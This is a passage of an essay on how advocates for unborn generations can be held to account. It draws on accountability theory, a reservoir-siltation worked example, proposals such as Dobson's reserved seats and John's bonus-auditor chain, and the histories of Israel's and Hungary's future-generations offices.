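# Holding advocates for future generations to account when the results arrive too late to check

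## What accountability requires and what is missing when the beneficiaries are unborn

An advocate for future generations is a person, office or system with a mandate to advance the interests of people not yet born. The usual case for having one starts from what Thompson (2010), in *Representing future generations*, calls presentism, the bias of democracies in favour of the living. He argues that this bias arises because voters discount the future, because rulers want results within their few years in power, and because the people who will live under today's laws have no voice in making them. Tremmel (2021), in *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, wants states to set up offices that represent their future citizens, and expects the design to differ from country to country.

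A few countries have created public offices to represent future generations. Israel's parliament had a Commission for Future Generations, whose only commissioner served from 2001 to 2006. Hungary's parliament elected an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, but from 2012 it reduced the post to a deputy position in a general ombudsman's office. Wales appointed a Future Generations Commissioner in 2016, and Price reports in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* that the office was still at work ten years later.

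Some researchers would give the same work to AI. An AI steward would be an AI system that holds an advocate's mandate, whether it only advises or also decides. *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* (Scheuermann and Aristidou, 2024) distinguishes voice rights, which let the system analyse data and make recommendations, from decision rights, which let it vote. According to *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), evaluators usually treat AI representatives as delegates and score them on how well they reproduce people's own survey answers or votes. Nobody can survey the unborn, so a steward would have to be what that paper calls a trustee, a system designed to act in people's best interests even where these differ from their immediate preferences. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users, but those users are alive and supply the views. None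 of these three works describes an AI steward in office.

Any advocate, human or not, may be lazy or mistaken, or may quietly serve someone else. The beneficiaries, the people it is supposed to serve, are not yet born, so they can't report these failures while there is still time to correct them.

### The client and the lawyer

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is narrower than the word's frequent political use to mean little more than good conduct. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. It need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, exposes mismanagement and leaves it to parliament to put pressure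 on the minister. Publishing documents does not meet the definition, because no particular forum has to scrutinise them. Accountability in this sense covers what the actor has already done.

In the simplest version of accountability, the forum is also the person served. Waldron (2014), in *Accountability*, takes this version as his model and illustrates it with lawyers, accountants and estate agents. Suppose a woman hires a lawyer to seek compensation from a builder over a leaking roof, and tells him to settle if the offer covers the repairs. She can observe his work because he owes her an account of it. Waldron holds that the lawyer may not leave her to find out for herself, and that he must explain a complicated settlement in a way she can follow. If the repairs then cost twice what he accepted, she can complain to him or to his profession's disciplinary tribunal, and she can dismiss him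 and hire someone else.

A person who will be born in 2120 can do none of this to an advocate at work today. She did not appoint the advocate, and she cannot instruct it or observe its work as it happens. By the time she can complain, the people responsible will probably be gone, so she cannot dismiss them either.

Living people can take over several of these steps. A parliament can appoint the advocate, write its mandate, demand reports and end its term. *Accountability in an unequal world* makes a general case for second-best forms of accountability where people are too weak to sanction those who have obligations towards them, and the unborn seem to be an extreme case. Others can hold the powers of appointment and dismissal, but the complaint is hard to hand over because it is also evidence from the person affected, such as the client who knows that her roof still leaks. Thompson quotes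 John Stuart Mill's view that each person "is the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests", and if Mill was even roughly right, a stand-in will miss things. How much is debatable. Thompson thinks it reasonable to assume that people in the remote future will not want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease, but he concedes that nobody can be confident they will want national parks.

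Call the stand-in a verifier: a living person or body that judges whether the advocate does its job, such as an auditor, a parliament or a court. A verifier differs from the client in one important way. The client decides for herself what counts as good work. A verifier has to get its standard from somewhere, and Waldron accordingly separates the accountability of an agent to a principal from what he calls forensic accountability, in which a tribunal assesses conduct against an established norm and the person is really answerable to the law rather than to anybody. The glossary of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *A Government fit for future generations* ties the idea to authorisation instead. There, accountability is an obligation to justify actions to another body in terms of an authorisation which that body gave. By this definition no advocate is accountable to the unborn,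 who have authorised nothing. (Political theorists disagree about whether anyone can represent them at all.)

Bovens and Waldron also disagree about sanctions. Bovens counts a relation as accountability only if the actor could face consequences. Waldron thinks the agent owes an account whenever the principal asks, whether or not a sanction might follow. Waldron's looser requirement is of limited help with an advocate for the unborn, because the people entitled to ask for an account do not exist yet.

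### Three gaps

An advocate for future generations faces three separate problems at once, which makes them easy to confuse. The beneficiaries are absent, the results come late, and nobody ever sees what would have happened without the advocate. Each problem also occurs alone in other cases, and looking at those cases is the best way to tell the three apart.

When a guardian decides on surgery for an unconscious patient, the beneficiary is absent in the sense that the patient can't appoint, instruct or question anyone. But the result of the operation may be clear within a week.

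When a pension adviser counsels a 25-year-old, neither of them will know for forty years whether the advice was good, but the client is present and can do everything the woman with the leaking roof can do. Thompson makes much the same distinction between neglect of future citizens and short-sightedness that hurts the same people later on. He calls short-sightedness more a failure of prudence than of morality, and thinks an appeal to self-interest can deal with it because the people who make the sacrifice also gain from it.

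Even a client who sees her lawyer's results quickly can't know what a different choice would have achieved. If he settles her claim for 40,000 pounds, she may have the money within days, but she will never know what a trial would have brought. She can at least compare him with other lawyers who handled similar claims. An advocate with a national mandate has few peers for comparison, and its results also depend on ministers, engineers, voters and the weather. Bovens calls a version of this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a policy that an outsider can hardly work out who did what.

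Even if verifiers lived forever and could wait for the result, two difficulties would remain. The verdict might come too late to repair anything, since, as Thompson notes, the effects of many laws are irreversible. Accountability also requires someone to face the consequences, and that person may be gone. Bovens observes that officials often leave before it becomes obvious that their ideas did not work, and he calls what remains "orphaned decisions". An AI steward might still be running when the result arrives, but the version that gave the advice probably would not be.

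The immortal auditor would only partly make up for the absence of the beneficiaries. People born in 2120 could eventually bring their complaints to the auditor, but they still would not have chosen their advocate or told the advocate what they wanted.

Even an immortal auditor could not observe what would have happened without the advocate's advice. Waiting probably makes the effect of the advice harder to isolate, because every year adds other decisions, droughts and price changes that also affect the outcome. The mortality of the checkers is therefore only part of the difficulty. Parliaments and audit offices already outlive their members, and a well-kept archive would give them some of the immortal auditor's advantages, but they still could not learn from it what the advocate had changed.

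### Three substitutes for the missing verdict

If the beneficiaries can't judge their advocates, a verifier has to judge them on some other basis. There are three main candidates, and a single decision can introduce them all.

A ministry plans a reservoir, which its engineers expect to fill with river silt in 100 years. *Economics of reservoir sedimentation and sustainable management of dams* (2001) describes it as accepted practice to let reservoirs fill with silt and leave the consequences to the future. The advocate for future generations advises the ministry to spend an extra 20 million on low outlets, through which the operators can flush silt downstream and keep the reservoir usable for longer. The people who will know best whether this was good advice are those who need water in 100 years.

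A leading indicator is something people can measure now and use to predict a later result. For the reservoir it is the yearly loss of storage, which surveyors can measure by mapping the bed. A reservoir that fills with silt in 100 years loses on average 1% of its original volume a year. IAHR (2020), the international association of hydraulic engineers, gives average rates from 0.68% a year in North America to 2.3% in China. At a steady 0.68%, about a third of the reservoir would be left after a century, while at 2.3% it would be full in year 44. A survey in year 10, when the advocate and the minister may well still be alive, would already show the difference, with 7% of the storage gone in one case and 23% in the other.

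That shortens the wait considerably if the rate holds, but a new dam upstream or a cleared forest could change it. The survey also can't show whether people will then want the valley used for storage. Surveys of similar reservoirs without the outlets would give some idea of what the outlets had achieved, but no survey can show whether the ministry would have built them without the advocate.

A process standard is a rule about how the advocate must work, so a verifier can judge the advocate without knowing the result. Before advising on a dam, for example, the advocate might have to obtain an independent study of the silt, compare at least one design that would keep the reservoir in use indefinitely, and establish who pays when the dam reaches the end of its life. An auditor could check all this from the file in an afternoon. Wales already has such rules for its public bodies, which must take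 account of five "ways of working": long-term thinking, prevention, integration, collaboration and involvement. The Welsh Auditor General examines how far the bodies have acted on these when setting their objectives.

An auditor who checks only the process behind an advocate's advice doesn't need to know how things turned out or what would have happened without the advice. But an advocate can commission a study, compare alternative designs, document the work and still give bad advice.

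A reasoned justification is a published argument for a decision that others can examine and contest. For the reservoir, much of the argument would depend on the discount rate, which sets how much less a pound due later counts than a pound due now. *Reservoir Sustainability and Sediment Management* objects that discounting in conventional cost-benefit analysis makes everything more than several decades away negligible. Suppose that removing the silted-up dam in year 100 will cost 100 million, and that avoiding this cost is the outlets' only benefit. At a discount rate of 4% a year, the future 100 million counts as about 2 million today, and spending 20 million on the outlets looks wasteful. At 1%, it counts as about 37 million, well above the price of the outlets.

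If a ministry has to publish the reasoning behind its decision, critics can challenge the discount rate it used and ask what else the calculation omits. *New Economic Paradigm for Sustainable Reservoir Sediment Management* identifies one possible omission: when a community decommissions a dam, later generations have fewer and more expensive places to store water. The 2001 study found that, for a very wide range of realistic values, sustainable management makes better economic sense than letting the reservoir fill with sediment, so a ministry that rejected the outlets would have to explain why its valley was an exception.

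Of the three substitutes, this one comes closest to the absent beneficiary, because the argument has to state what she is supposed to want, and living people can dispute it on her behalf. It also makes the counterfactual explicit, as an estimate that others can check. But a sound argument doesn't show why the advocate made the choice. The advocate may have settled on the outlets for some other reason and written the case afterwards, and the reasons an AI steward gives may not be the ones that produced its advice.

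## Theoretical arguments about whom an advocate for the unborn can answer to

A verifier can survey the silt, check the file or dispute the discount rate, but someone must first decide that the verifier is entitled to judge the advocate. A client who hires a lawyer over a leaking roof is entitled to judge the lawyer because she did the hiring. Political theorists have proposed several substitutes for the client when the advocate represents the unborn. All are living people or rules written by living people, and theorists disagree about whether that is good enough.

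### Can anyone represent the unborn?

Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey, in *Enfranchising the future*, use Pitkin's account of political representation to explain the standard objection. When Congress passes a law, people can say that Americans have acted through Congress, because Americans appoint their representatives and can remove them, and because what Congress does bears some relation to American interests. The unborn can neither appoint nor remove anyone, so it makes little sense to say that the people of 2120 acted through a commissioner who took office last year. Calling the commissioner a guardian or an advocate claims less than calling them a representative, because nobody attributes the acts of a guardian or an advocate to the ward in this way.

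The importance of calling the office-holder a "representative" depends on why the office exists. Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, distinguishes a reason of justice from a reason of democracy. If the aim is justice, the office is a tool for a fairer distribution between generations, and a country should abolish it if it fails or its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. If the aim is democracy, the office exists because people whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Those who want the office for the sake of justice can call its holder an advocate instead, but this doesn't meet the democratic aim, because the unborn still have no say.

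The democratic argument has other weaknesses. Zwarthoed reports Beckman's view that today's laws don't affect future people in the legal sense, because every generation can change the laws it inherits. Physical effects, such as a valley filled with silt, are harder to reverse. And if everyone affected gets an equal vote, the unborn could outnumber the living and win every vote, so they must be given less weight or a different power, such as a veto. The argument from justice seems stronger, but it makes the office's right to exist depend on results that arrive too late to check.

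An advocate might not need an appointment if everybody knew what future people will need and could check the advocate's work against it. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey doubt that anyone knows enough, and add that future people will disagree among themselves. In the reservoir case, people in 2060 would pay to maintain the outlets and lose some water whenever the operators flush the silt, while people in 2120 would get most of the benefit. An advocate can nearly always find some future group that would have welcomed its advice. Karnein, whose work Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey discuss, warns that representatives may use the unborn as cover for their own agendas.

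Some theorists reply that representation doesn't need an election. Rehfeld thinks a person represents a group once the relevant audience accepts that person as its representative. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children sue over logging licences on behalf of themselves and future generations. On Rehfeld's account, the court's acceptance could make the children representatives of the unborn, but it doesn't show that they represented them well. Rehfeld also lets the audience choose whatever rule it finds appropriate for recognising a representative, which is hard to accept if the audience is a parliament that would prefer a quiet advocate.

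Mansbridge bases representation on shared interests or commitments. A gay legislator can act for gay people in districts that never elected him, and a legislator might act for people in other centuries in the same way, provided that they want similar things. Pettit compares independent bodies to juries, which do what the people they represent would do in their place. But he assumes that those people largely accept the body's criteria, and the unborn can't tell anyone whether they do. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey therefore think that a body acting for the unborn needs a clear brief and close scrutiny by parliament, auditors and the media, so living people would still do the checking.

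### The advocate helps decide who its clients will be

Even if a person born in 2120 could testify today, Parfit's non-identity problem would remain. Policies affect who has children with whom, and when, and so which people are born. Suppose a government ignores its advocate and lets every reservoir in the country fill with silt. Farming moves, towns shrink or grow, and a woman born in 2120 has to buy her water from a tanker. If the government had listened to the advocate, her great-grandparents would probably never have met. If her life is worth living, she can't say that the government's choice left her worse off, because she would not otherwise have existed.

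An advocate for future generations influences which people will exist, a power lawyers don't have over their clients. The client with the leaking roof can complain that a better lawyer would have won her a better settlement. The woman in 2120 can't make the same complaint about her advocate, however much evidence she has, because the choices that would have kept the reservoirs full would also have led to other people being born instead of her.

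Many philosophers resist the conclusion that nobody has been harmed. A related argument is that people who don't exist have no rights, so nobody can owe them anything. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey trace two replies to Gosseries. One is that future people will have rights once they exist, and those rights already limit what we may do. The other is that duties can exist without anybody holding a matching right.

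Utilitarians can avoid the non-identity problem more directly. They compare the population that would live under one policy with the different population that would live under another, and prefer the outcome with more welfare. Thompson objects that this removes the reason most citizens find persuasive, which is that particular people will suffer. He reports that some utilitarians have suggested not publicising the problem widely. He also objects to maximising total welfare. Ten million people with a welfare of 10 each have a total of 100 million, while 60 million people with a welfare of 2 each have a total of 120 million. A verifier who judged advocates by total welfare would have to rate an advocate more highly for bringing about the second outcome, even though the country would be more crowded and each person much worse off.

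A more modest reply is to use a standard that mentions no individuals. A reservoir that still has most of its storage in 2120 serves whoever lives near it, so an auditor can check the storage without knowing who they are. This seems enough to make verification possible. But the advocate then answers to a norm rather than to the people affected, which is close to what Waldron calls forensic accountability. Somebody alive also still has to choose the norm.

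### Environmentalists as a substitute electorate

Andrew Dobson proposed in 1996 that people who already care about the future should cast the votes that the unborn cannot. Ekeli (2016) describes the plan in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*. Parliament would reserve some seats for representatives of future generations, and only members of the "environmental sustainability lobby" could stand or vote for them. Dobson assumes that these voters care about posterity and understand environmental problems, so they would vote out a representative who neglected the job. They would then be the advocate's forum in Bovens's sense.

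Ekeli points out that environmentalists would have two votes and everyone else one. Dobson answers that they could give up their ordinary vote, and Ekeli accepts that this might work. Ekeli also thinks the special representatives would be too weak to restrain a short-sighted majority. Dobson never said how many seats they should have, but 5% of a 200-seat parliament would be ten. Ten representatives could bargain and raise issues, but a determined majority could ignore them.

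The more serious objection is to the choice of electorate. Environmentalists aren't the only people who care about later generations, and pension schemes and budget deficits affect those generations too. People also reasonably disagree about what is best for posterity, and Ekeli objects that Dobson gives one side a privileged position before the debate starts. Some environmental groups oppose large dams on principle, so an advocate who recommended outlets to keep a dam working for another century might lose the seat, whatever people in 2120 would have thought.

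Quotas for young members of parliament have a similar problem. Young people will see more of the future than old people, but most won't live to see the 22nd century, and they may prefer flood protection in their own lifetimes to emission cuts with distant benefits. According to Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey, the evidence is mixed on whether young people discount the future less than old people do.

Ekeli would let any third of the legislators delay a bill until after the next election, or demand a referendum, if they can make an initial case that the law might seriously harm posterity. Their opponents then have to rebut that case, and a constitutional court settles disputes. The electorate stays the same, nobody gets an extra vote, and the advocates have to put their argument on record, where a court can reject it. But these legislators still depend on ordinary voters, whose impatience was the original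 complaint, and Ekeli can only hope that future-minded legislators will use the power as he intends.

### Trustees of the democratic process

Thompson thinks that reserved seats of any kind are meant to give those who represent the future a constituency like any other representative's, and that this sacrifices equal votes or free association. He would prefer independent trustees with the narrower job of protecting future citizens' ability to govern themselves, leaving those citizens to decide what they want.

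Thompson offers two versions. In the less demanding one, each generation must leave its successors at least as much capacity for collective decisions as it has, much as Locke allowed people to appropriate land if they left "enough and as good" for others. In the more demanding one, each generation must maximise its successors' control up to the point where its own begins to shrink. Thompson doesn't choose between them, though he worries that the second is too demanding.

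The idea avoids the non-identity problem, since it refers to no particular person, and it requires far fewer predictions than trying to look after future welfare in general. A verifier could also check some of it today, for example whether a government is making a constitution harder to amend or weakening the courts. But it leaves out a lot. If a country passed on free elections and honest courts together with empty reservoirs and poisoned soil, its trustees would have little to say about the water unless the shortage threatened to bring down those institutions. Thompson does mention that future citizens need robust social institutions, but if trustees stretch that phrase to cover water, soil and energy, they will again have to judge future welfare.

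Karnein raises a different objection to the appeal to autonomy. People who respect someone's autonomy usually defer to that person's preferences rather than substituting their own judgement, but today's trustees can't defer to preferences that nobody has yet. Thompson could reply that protecting people's means of choice interferes less than choosing for them, which seems correct but incomplete as an answer.

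Thompson says that his trustees' lack of accountability to future citizens "cannot be avoided". Private trustees have a legal standard of care, but his would answer to the requirements of their role. He draws on research showing that a role can change how its holder thinks and acts, and he takes the Roman tribunes as a partial model. They defended the plebs, stood apart from ordinary politics and answered only to themselves while in office. This argument gives a reason to expect some trustees to behave well, but it gives outsiders no way to tell which ones do.

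### Would the unborn have accepted this person?

Byskov and Hyams argue in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* that a representative's legitimacy depends on hypothetical acceptance, meaning that we can reasonably expect future generations would approve of the representative if they could. They compare this with medicine, where a close relative may consent to treatment for a patient who can't. The relative can't choose freely and has to ask what the patient would have wanted.

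The analogy has a gap, because nobody has met the people of 2120, while a daughter who consents for her unconscious father has known him for decades and can recall what he thought about hospitals. Byskov and Hyams acknowledge that any candidate could claim future people's approval and that such claims would be very difficult to judge, so they derive two criteria that a selection panel could apply. Representatives should have lived with the effects of climate change or with the hazards it will make worse, and they should be motivated to act for future people. Candidates can fake motivation, so the panel should look for shared experience as evidence of it too. Psychologists have found that shared experience often produces empathy, and that empathy leads people to help. By these criteria, the best representatives are communities that climate change has already hurt. An AI steward would not meet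 the experience criterion, because it has lived through no flood or drought.

People who need a flood wall now may prefer it to emission cuts that would bring benefits in eighty years, and they may fund it with debt that later generations must repay. Byskov and Hyams raise this objection themselves but think it unlikely to matter much in practice. They argue that reducing inequality, for example, would help both current and future victims, and that empathy should resolve the remaining conflicts. They may be right, but the choices are harder when the two groups compete for the same money.

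Byskov and Hyams also quote a more fundamental objection from Dworkin, who thought that an appeal to hypothetical agreement adds nothing to the argument that a proposal is fair. If the outlets are a fair use of 20 million, the ministry can explain why without appealing to the imagined consent of people in 2120, and that consent can't make an unfair use fair. Byskov and Hyams take no position on this objection and think their criteria hold either way. The more important limit for accountability is that the criteria concern who gets the job. Once a flood victim has taken office, a verifier can't use them to tell whether she does it well.

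### Participation by the living

An unelected office that parliament can abolish needs supporters. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey cite Graham Smith, along with Ludvig Beckman and Fredrik Uggla, as proposing that such offices build public engagement into their work. An office might take complaints from the public or visit communities, and the support it gained would make it more confident and harder to abolish. A country could instead protect the office in its constitution, but the office would then be harder to create and would lose the legitimacy that comes from elected politicians being able to abolish it.

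Participation also makes up for weaknesses of expert staff. An environmental lawyer has no special authority to decide which future people count, or whose needs come first when needs conflict, because these are not technical questions. Experts also often come from similar social backgrounds, so they may overlook interests that a broader public would notice.

Public participation can only include people who are already alive. Villagers who will lose their fields to a reservoir have every right to be heard, but they will talk about their fields rather than about future generations. If an advocate is needed because voters are short-sighted, it is odd to make the advocate depend on the approval of more voters. Participation is valuable because it can make the office legitimate to the people who could close it, but it doesn't give the office any authority from the unborn.

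Defenders can answer that people behave differently when they have to speak for someone else. Zwarthoed summarises the arguments of some theorists of deliberative democracy, who expect people to take future interests more seriously if they have to justify their views to someone who represents those interests. John, in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, cites a Japanese survey that asked parents to cast a vote on behalf of their children. A sizeable minority chose a different party from their usual one. John calls this evidence limited, and it may not apply to advocates for the unborn, because these parents knew the children they were voting for.

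### Bonuses from the next generation

None of the stand-ins discussed so far gains or loses anything depending on how the future turns out. Tyler John wants to change this with money. His idea is part of a wider programme of reform that he developed with the philosopher William MacAskill. Harris reports in *Summary* that their 2021 chapter recommends an assembly for the future, among other measures. In John's design, citizens drawn by lot serve a single term of three to five years. About 30 years later, auditors set their pension bonuses according to what has happened since.

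On its own, this gives the members a reason to think only 30 years ahead. John therefore has each later assembly audit an earlier one, and has the assembly after that judge the audit. With a gap of 25 years, the assembly of 2030 wants to please the assembly of 2055, which wants to please the assembly of 2080. If this works, the members of 2030 have a financial reason to care about 2130, although none of them will live to see it.

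That chain has four handovers. If the mandate has a 0.9 probability of surviving each one intact, its chance of surviving all four is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the chain breaks within the century in about one case in three. With 0.8 per handover, the chance of survival falls to 0.41. Even 0.9 may be too high, given how soon Israel and Hungary closed or demoted their offices.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the chance is 0.9 at every handover, whatever happened before. If that is wrong, the result could be too low or too high. Suppose that half of all countries have stable institutions and the mandate always survives there, while in the other half it has a 0.8 chance of surviving each handover. The average chance of surviving the first handover is still 0.9, but the average chance of surviving all four is (1 + 0.8^4)/2, or about 0.70. If instead people gradually forget why they wanted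 the office, and the chance falls from 0.9 at the first handover to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 at the next three, only about 30% of mandates last the century.

The assumption also obscures how advocates' own conduct affects whether their institution survives. John argues that a sensible state would repeal an assembly that ignored its mandate, so good work should improve an assembly's chances. But doing the job well can also put an institution at risk. According to Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey, the Israeli commission ended partly because it was perceived as having too much authority to interfere with parliament. If governments tend to abolish the advocates who get in their way, the mandates that survive for a century may be the ones that achieved least, and an advocate who wants a pension has a reason to avoid challenging the government.

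Even if the office survives, the members of 2030 have to trust a promise that their future auditors never made. By 2055 the outlets will either have been built or not, and paying a bonus to the people who recommended them won't improve the water supply, so the auditors need some other reason to pay. John answers that the auditors' own bonuses depend on judging fairly, but then the next assembly needs a reason to judge them fairly too. If everyone knows that the assembly of 2130 is the last, nobody will reward it, so it has no financial reason to judge the assembly of 2105 fairly. The assembly of 2105 can foresee this, so it has no financial reason to be fair to the assembly of 2080, and so on back to 2030.

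One solution is to choose final auditors with a strong sense of justice. Juries do their work without bonuses, and people who have suffered from bad decisions would probably want to judge those decisions properly. But John admits that the scheme would fail if the auditors' motives were in doubt. The other solution is to have no known last assembly, so that each one can expect a successor. An appendix by the economist Charlotte Siegmann gives the condition for this to work, γ < 1 − δ. Here γ is what an auditor personally gains, perhaps in gratitude, from giving away a pound of bonus money, and δ is the share of a promised pound's value lost to delay and risk.

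Suppose an auditor has an 80% chance of living to collect her bonus, the scheme has a 90% chance of lasting until then, and she discounts the bonus at 3% a year over 25 years. A promised pound is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.48 to her, or about 34 pence. John thinks people generally value their own money at least several times more than strangers' money. If they value it three times as much, γ is about 0.33 and the scheme only just works. If γ were 0.4, the bonus for honest judging would have to keep growing indefinitely, by about 16% at every handover.

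Passing this test doesn't guarantee good results. Successive auditors could also agree, without ever meeting, to pay every predecessor in full whatever they did. John expects the honest arrangement to win, partly because officials will hear about that one and partly because the public would repeal a corrupt assembly. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because people in 2055 may resent what the assembly of 2030 did to them but still benefit if their own assembly neglects people in 2080. John also wants countries to guarantee that auditors will pay the bonuses even after a repeal, but a parliament that can abolish the office can usually abolish the guarantee too.

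The auditors of 2055 would have an advantage over anyone who judges the advocate now, because they would have seen 25 years of results. But they would not know what would have happened without the advice, and John leaves open whether they should judge the advice by how things turned out or by what the assembly could have known. A pension also motivates only an official who wants one. An AI steward has no obvious use for a pension, though the company that runs the system could lose money.

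### What argument can and cannot settle

Theory establishes that whoever judges the advocate will get the authority to do so from the living, and that the standard for results in the distant future can't be whether a particular person ended up worse off. Money alone also won't keep a chain of auditors honest if everyone knows which auditor will be last.

Most of the remaining arguments depend on factual claims. Dobson's argument requires environmentalists to want roughly what later generations will want, and Thompson's requires officials to grow into their role when nobody can punish them. Byskov and Hyams's argument requires people who have suffered from floods to care about flood victims they will never meet. Each claim is plausible but could be false for a particular office in a particular country. Nobody has tried anything like John's assembly, so the 0.9 in the handover calculation is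 only an illustration, and a better number would have to come from the history of real offices.

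## The case records of Israel and Hungary

Israel's commission lasted one term, and Hungary's commissioner lost his independence after less than four years. In both countries parliament created the office, chose its head, and later closed or demoted it. Parliament's assessment of each office's work therefore mattered most, although part of that work was to criticise parliament's bills.

### A commissioner inside the Knesset

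In October 2000 Yosef Lapid, leader of the secular-liberal Shinui party, introduced a private bill in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. According to the bill's explanatory notes, which the Knesset Commission for Future Generations later printed in a paper about its own work, politicians deal with what worries their voters and leave the rest to "another government or another Knesset". The notes give the millennium bug as an example of a problem that foresight might have prevented.

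Lapid at first wanted a more powerful body. Kopča (2024) reports in *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations* that ministers would have had to consult this body before issuing any regulation of special interest to future generations. The coalition agreed only to a unit within parliament, with no say on defence or foreign affairs. The final law also left out Lapid's definition of future generations, which had covered only people not yet born.

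Under the law, passed in March 2001, the Knesset's secretariat sent the commissioner every bill, and he told the Speaker which ones mattered to future generations. The Speaker told the chairs of the committees in charge, who had to invite the commissioner to their debates. They had to agree the timing with him and give him reasonable time to collect data and write an evaluation. A summary of his evaluation went to the full Knesset with the bill. He could demand documents from any body that the State Comptroller inspects, unless another law forbade it or the responsible minister saw a risk to security, foreign relations or public safety.

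The law did not let the commissioner block a bill, but the clause about reasonable time came close. If a committee had to finish a bill by 31 December and the commissioner asked in the second week of December for six weeks to study its effect on groundwater, the chair would have to miss the deadline or remove the part that worried the commissioner. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights Ombudsman*, writes that the commission claimed time for an informed opinion even when the law obliged the Knesset to decide by a certain date, and that this amounted to an informal veto. The clause doesn't settle who decides how much time is reasonable. In the unofficial English translation, the time is "at his discretion", and "his" could refer to the chair or the commissioner.

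Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge and former legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee, was Israel's only Commissioner for Future Generations. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes him saying he "rarely invoked" his power to delay legislation, and then only behind the scenes, because it risked making enemies on all sides. The power could still have worked as an informal veto, since a committee chair who expects a delay will negotiate early. But his rare, private use of it makes his influence hard to measure. According to the commission's flow chart, he did not need to submit an opinion if a committee settled changes with him in advance. Some of his most successful interventions may therefore have left nothing on file, and a verifier who counted opinions and delays would have missed them.

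The Speaker appointed the commissioner, with the approval of the Knesset's House Committee, after a selection committee of six had recommended at least two candidates. Three of the six were members of the Knesset, and the House Committee picked the other three, who were academics. The Speaker could renew the five-year term. During the term, the Speaker and the House Committee could dismiss the commissioner only for misconduct, permanent incapacity or a serious conviction, and they had to hear him first. The Knesset also paid for the office and debated its annual report. In Bovens's terms, the Knesset was the forum to which Shoham owed an account, and it could impose the consequences itself.

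### What the commission did

Nira Lamay Rachlevsky, the former deputy commissioner, told Kopča that the commission had argued for a sentence in the first section of the Coastline Act that makes the coast the property of the public and of future generations. The Act includes that sentence, which a verifier can check. But whether it keeps the beaches open in 2120 depends on courts, ministers and developers, and nobody knows what the section would have said without the commission.

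Shoham also sat on the steering committee for a mandatory pension law, after wrong forecasts had left the country's pension funds in deficit. This was long-term work, but many of the people it protected were alive and could vote. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development reports that the commission looked for issues where it could have the most effect. That is sensible for a small office, but it probably favours causes that already have living supporters over those that interest nobody else, where the unborn may need an advocate most.

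Kopča reports that in five years the commission dealt with 273 issues and published 145 position papers. It initiated 166 bills, of which 93 (56%) passed. The average member of the Knesset submitted about ten bills in the same period, and two or three of them passed.

The comparison favors the commission, but it isn't clear what "initiated" means. According to the commission's paper, it had the authority to initiate bills, but the 2001 law doesn't list this among the commissioner's functions, so sympathetic members may have introduced some of the 166. A high success rate could also mean that the commission avoided difficult bills. Even if it wrote all 93 laws, the count measures only its output. A person born in 2120 would want to know which laws they were and whether they worked.

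### An empty post, then a repeal

Shoham's term ended in 2006. The law required the Speaker to appoint a successor at least thirty days earlier, "if at all possible", but the Speaker appointed no one. Rachlevsky considers this a breach of the law. A petition to the Supreme Court demanded an appointment, but none followed. After the post had been empty for several months, the Knesset passed a bill to abolish it. According to Kopča, this was the fourth such bill, and the earlier ones had stood little chance.

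*Institutions for a Sustainable Future* (2021), a book chapter about the commission, also dates its work to 2001 through 2006. Krajnyák and Kopča both date the abolition to 2007, but they rely on later accounts rather than the repealing act, so the year of repeal is less certain than the year of the vacancy.

The order of events mattered because the law protected a sitting commissioner quite well, with limited grounds for dismissal and a right to a hearing, but didn't protect a vacant post. The law let a staff member stand in during a vacancy, but a temporary substitute is in a weak position to defend an institution. Nobody had to accuse Shoham of anything or show that he had served future generations badly.

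The official reason for the repeal was money. In a 2013 study quoted by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, Teschner, of the Knesset's research centre, cited both the cost and members' feeling that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. The member who sponsored the repeal argued that every law should take care of future generations anyway, so taxpayers did not need to fund a special office for it.

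Another member complained that the commission failed to separate presenting facts and a range of positions from deciding "morally what is good and what is bad". The law gives his complaint some support, since under it the commissioner was to provide "data and assessments" and follow purely professional considerations. The commission also said that its opinions had to be academic in character and include comparative research. On this reading, the complaint is that Shoham broke a process standard, and somebody could test it by counting how many of the 145 position papers set out the options fairly before recommending one.

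But the same law also asked for recommendations, and a recommendation about future generations requires moral judgement. Research may show how much open coast a new marina would use up, but not how much that loss matters to people in 2120 compared with jobs for people today. If the Knesset wanted only research findings, it already had a research department to provide them. There was a proposal to move the commission into that department, but its head refused because of the controversy.

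Rachlevsky calls the money an excuse. She thinks members felt threatened by a commissioner who was always warning about dangers and got a lot of press coverage, and that business groups may have felt threatened too. She is hardly neutral, and Kopča had to work from notes because she did not want the interview recorded. But she also points out that the Speaker could have appointed someone quieter if members had objected only to Shoham's style, and that argument doesn't depend on her neutrality. Closing the office suggests that members objected to the job as well.

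None of these critics argued that the commission had misjudged what later generations would need. The complaint about cost comes closest, because an office can be too expensive for the good it does. But to show that, someone would have had to estimate how much good the commission did, and none of the accounts mentions an attempt to do so.

### Hungary's independent commissioner

The proposal for Hungary's office came from outside parliament. In 2000 the campaign group Védegylet put forward a draft law by László Sólyom, a former president of the Constitutional Court, and soon afterwards helped set up a shadow ombudsman that took up cases as if the law were already in force. Parliament created the post almost unanimously in 2007. Debisso and Szabó (2021), in *An Institution for a Sustainable Future*, think public support and the influence of Sólyom, by then President of the Republic, were decisive.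 Sólyom nominated the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, and in May 2008 two thirds of parliament elected him for six years.

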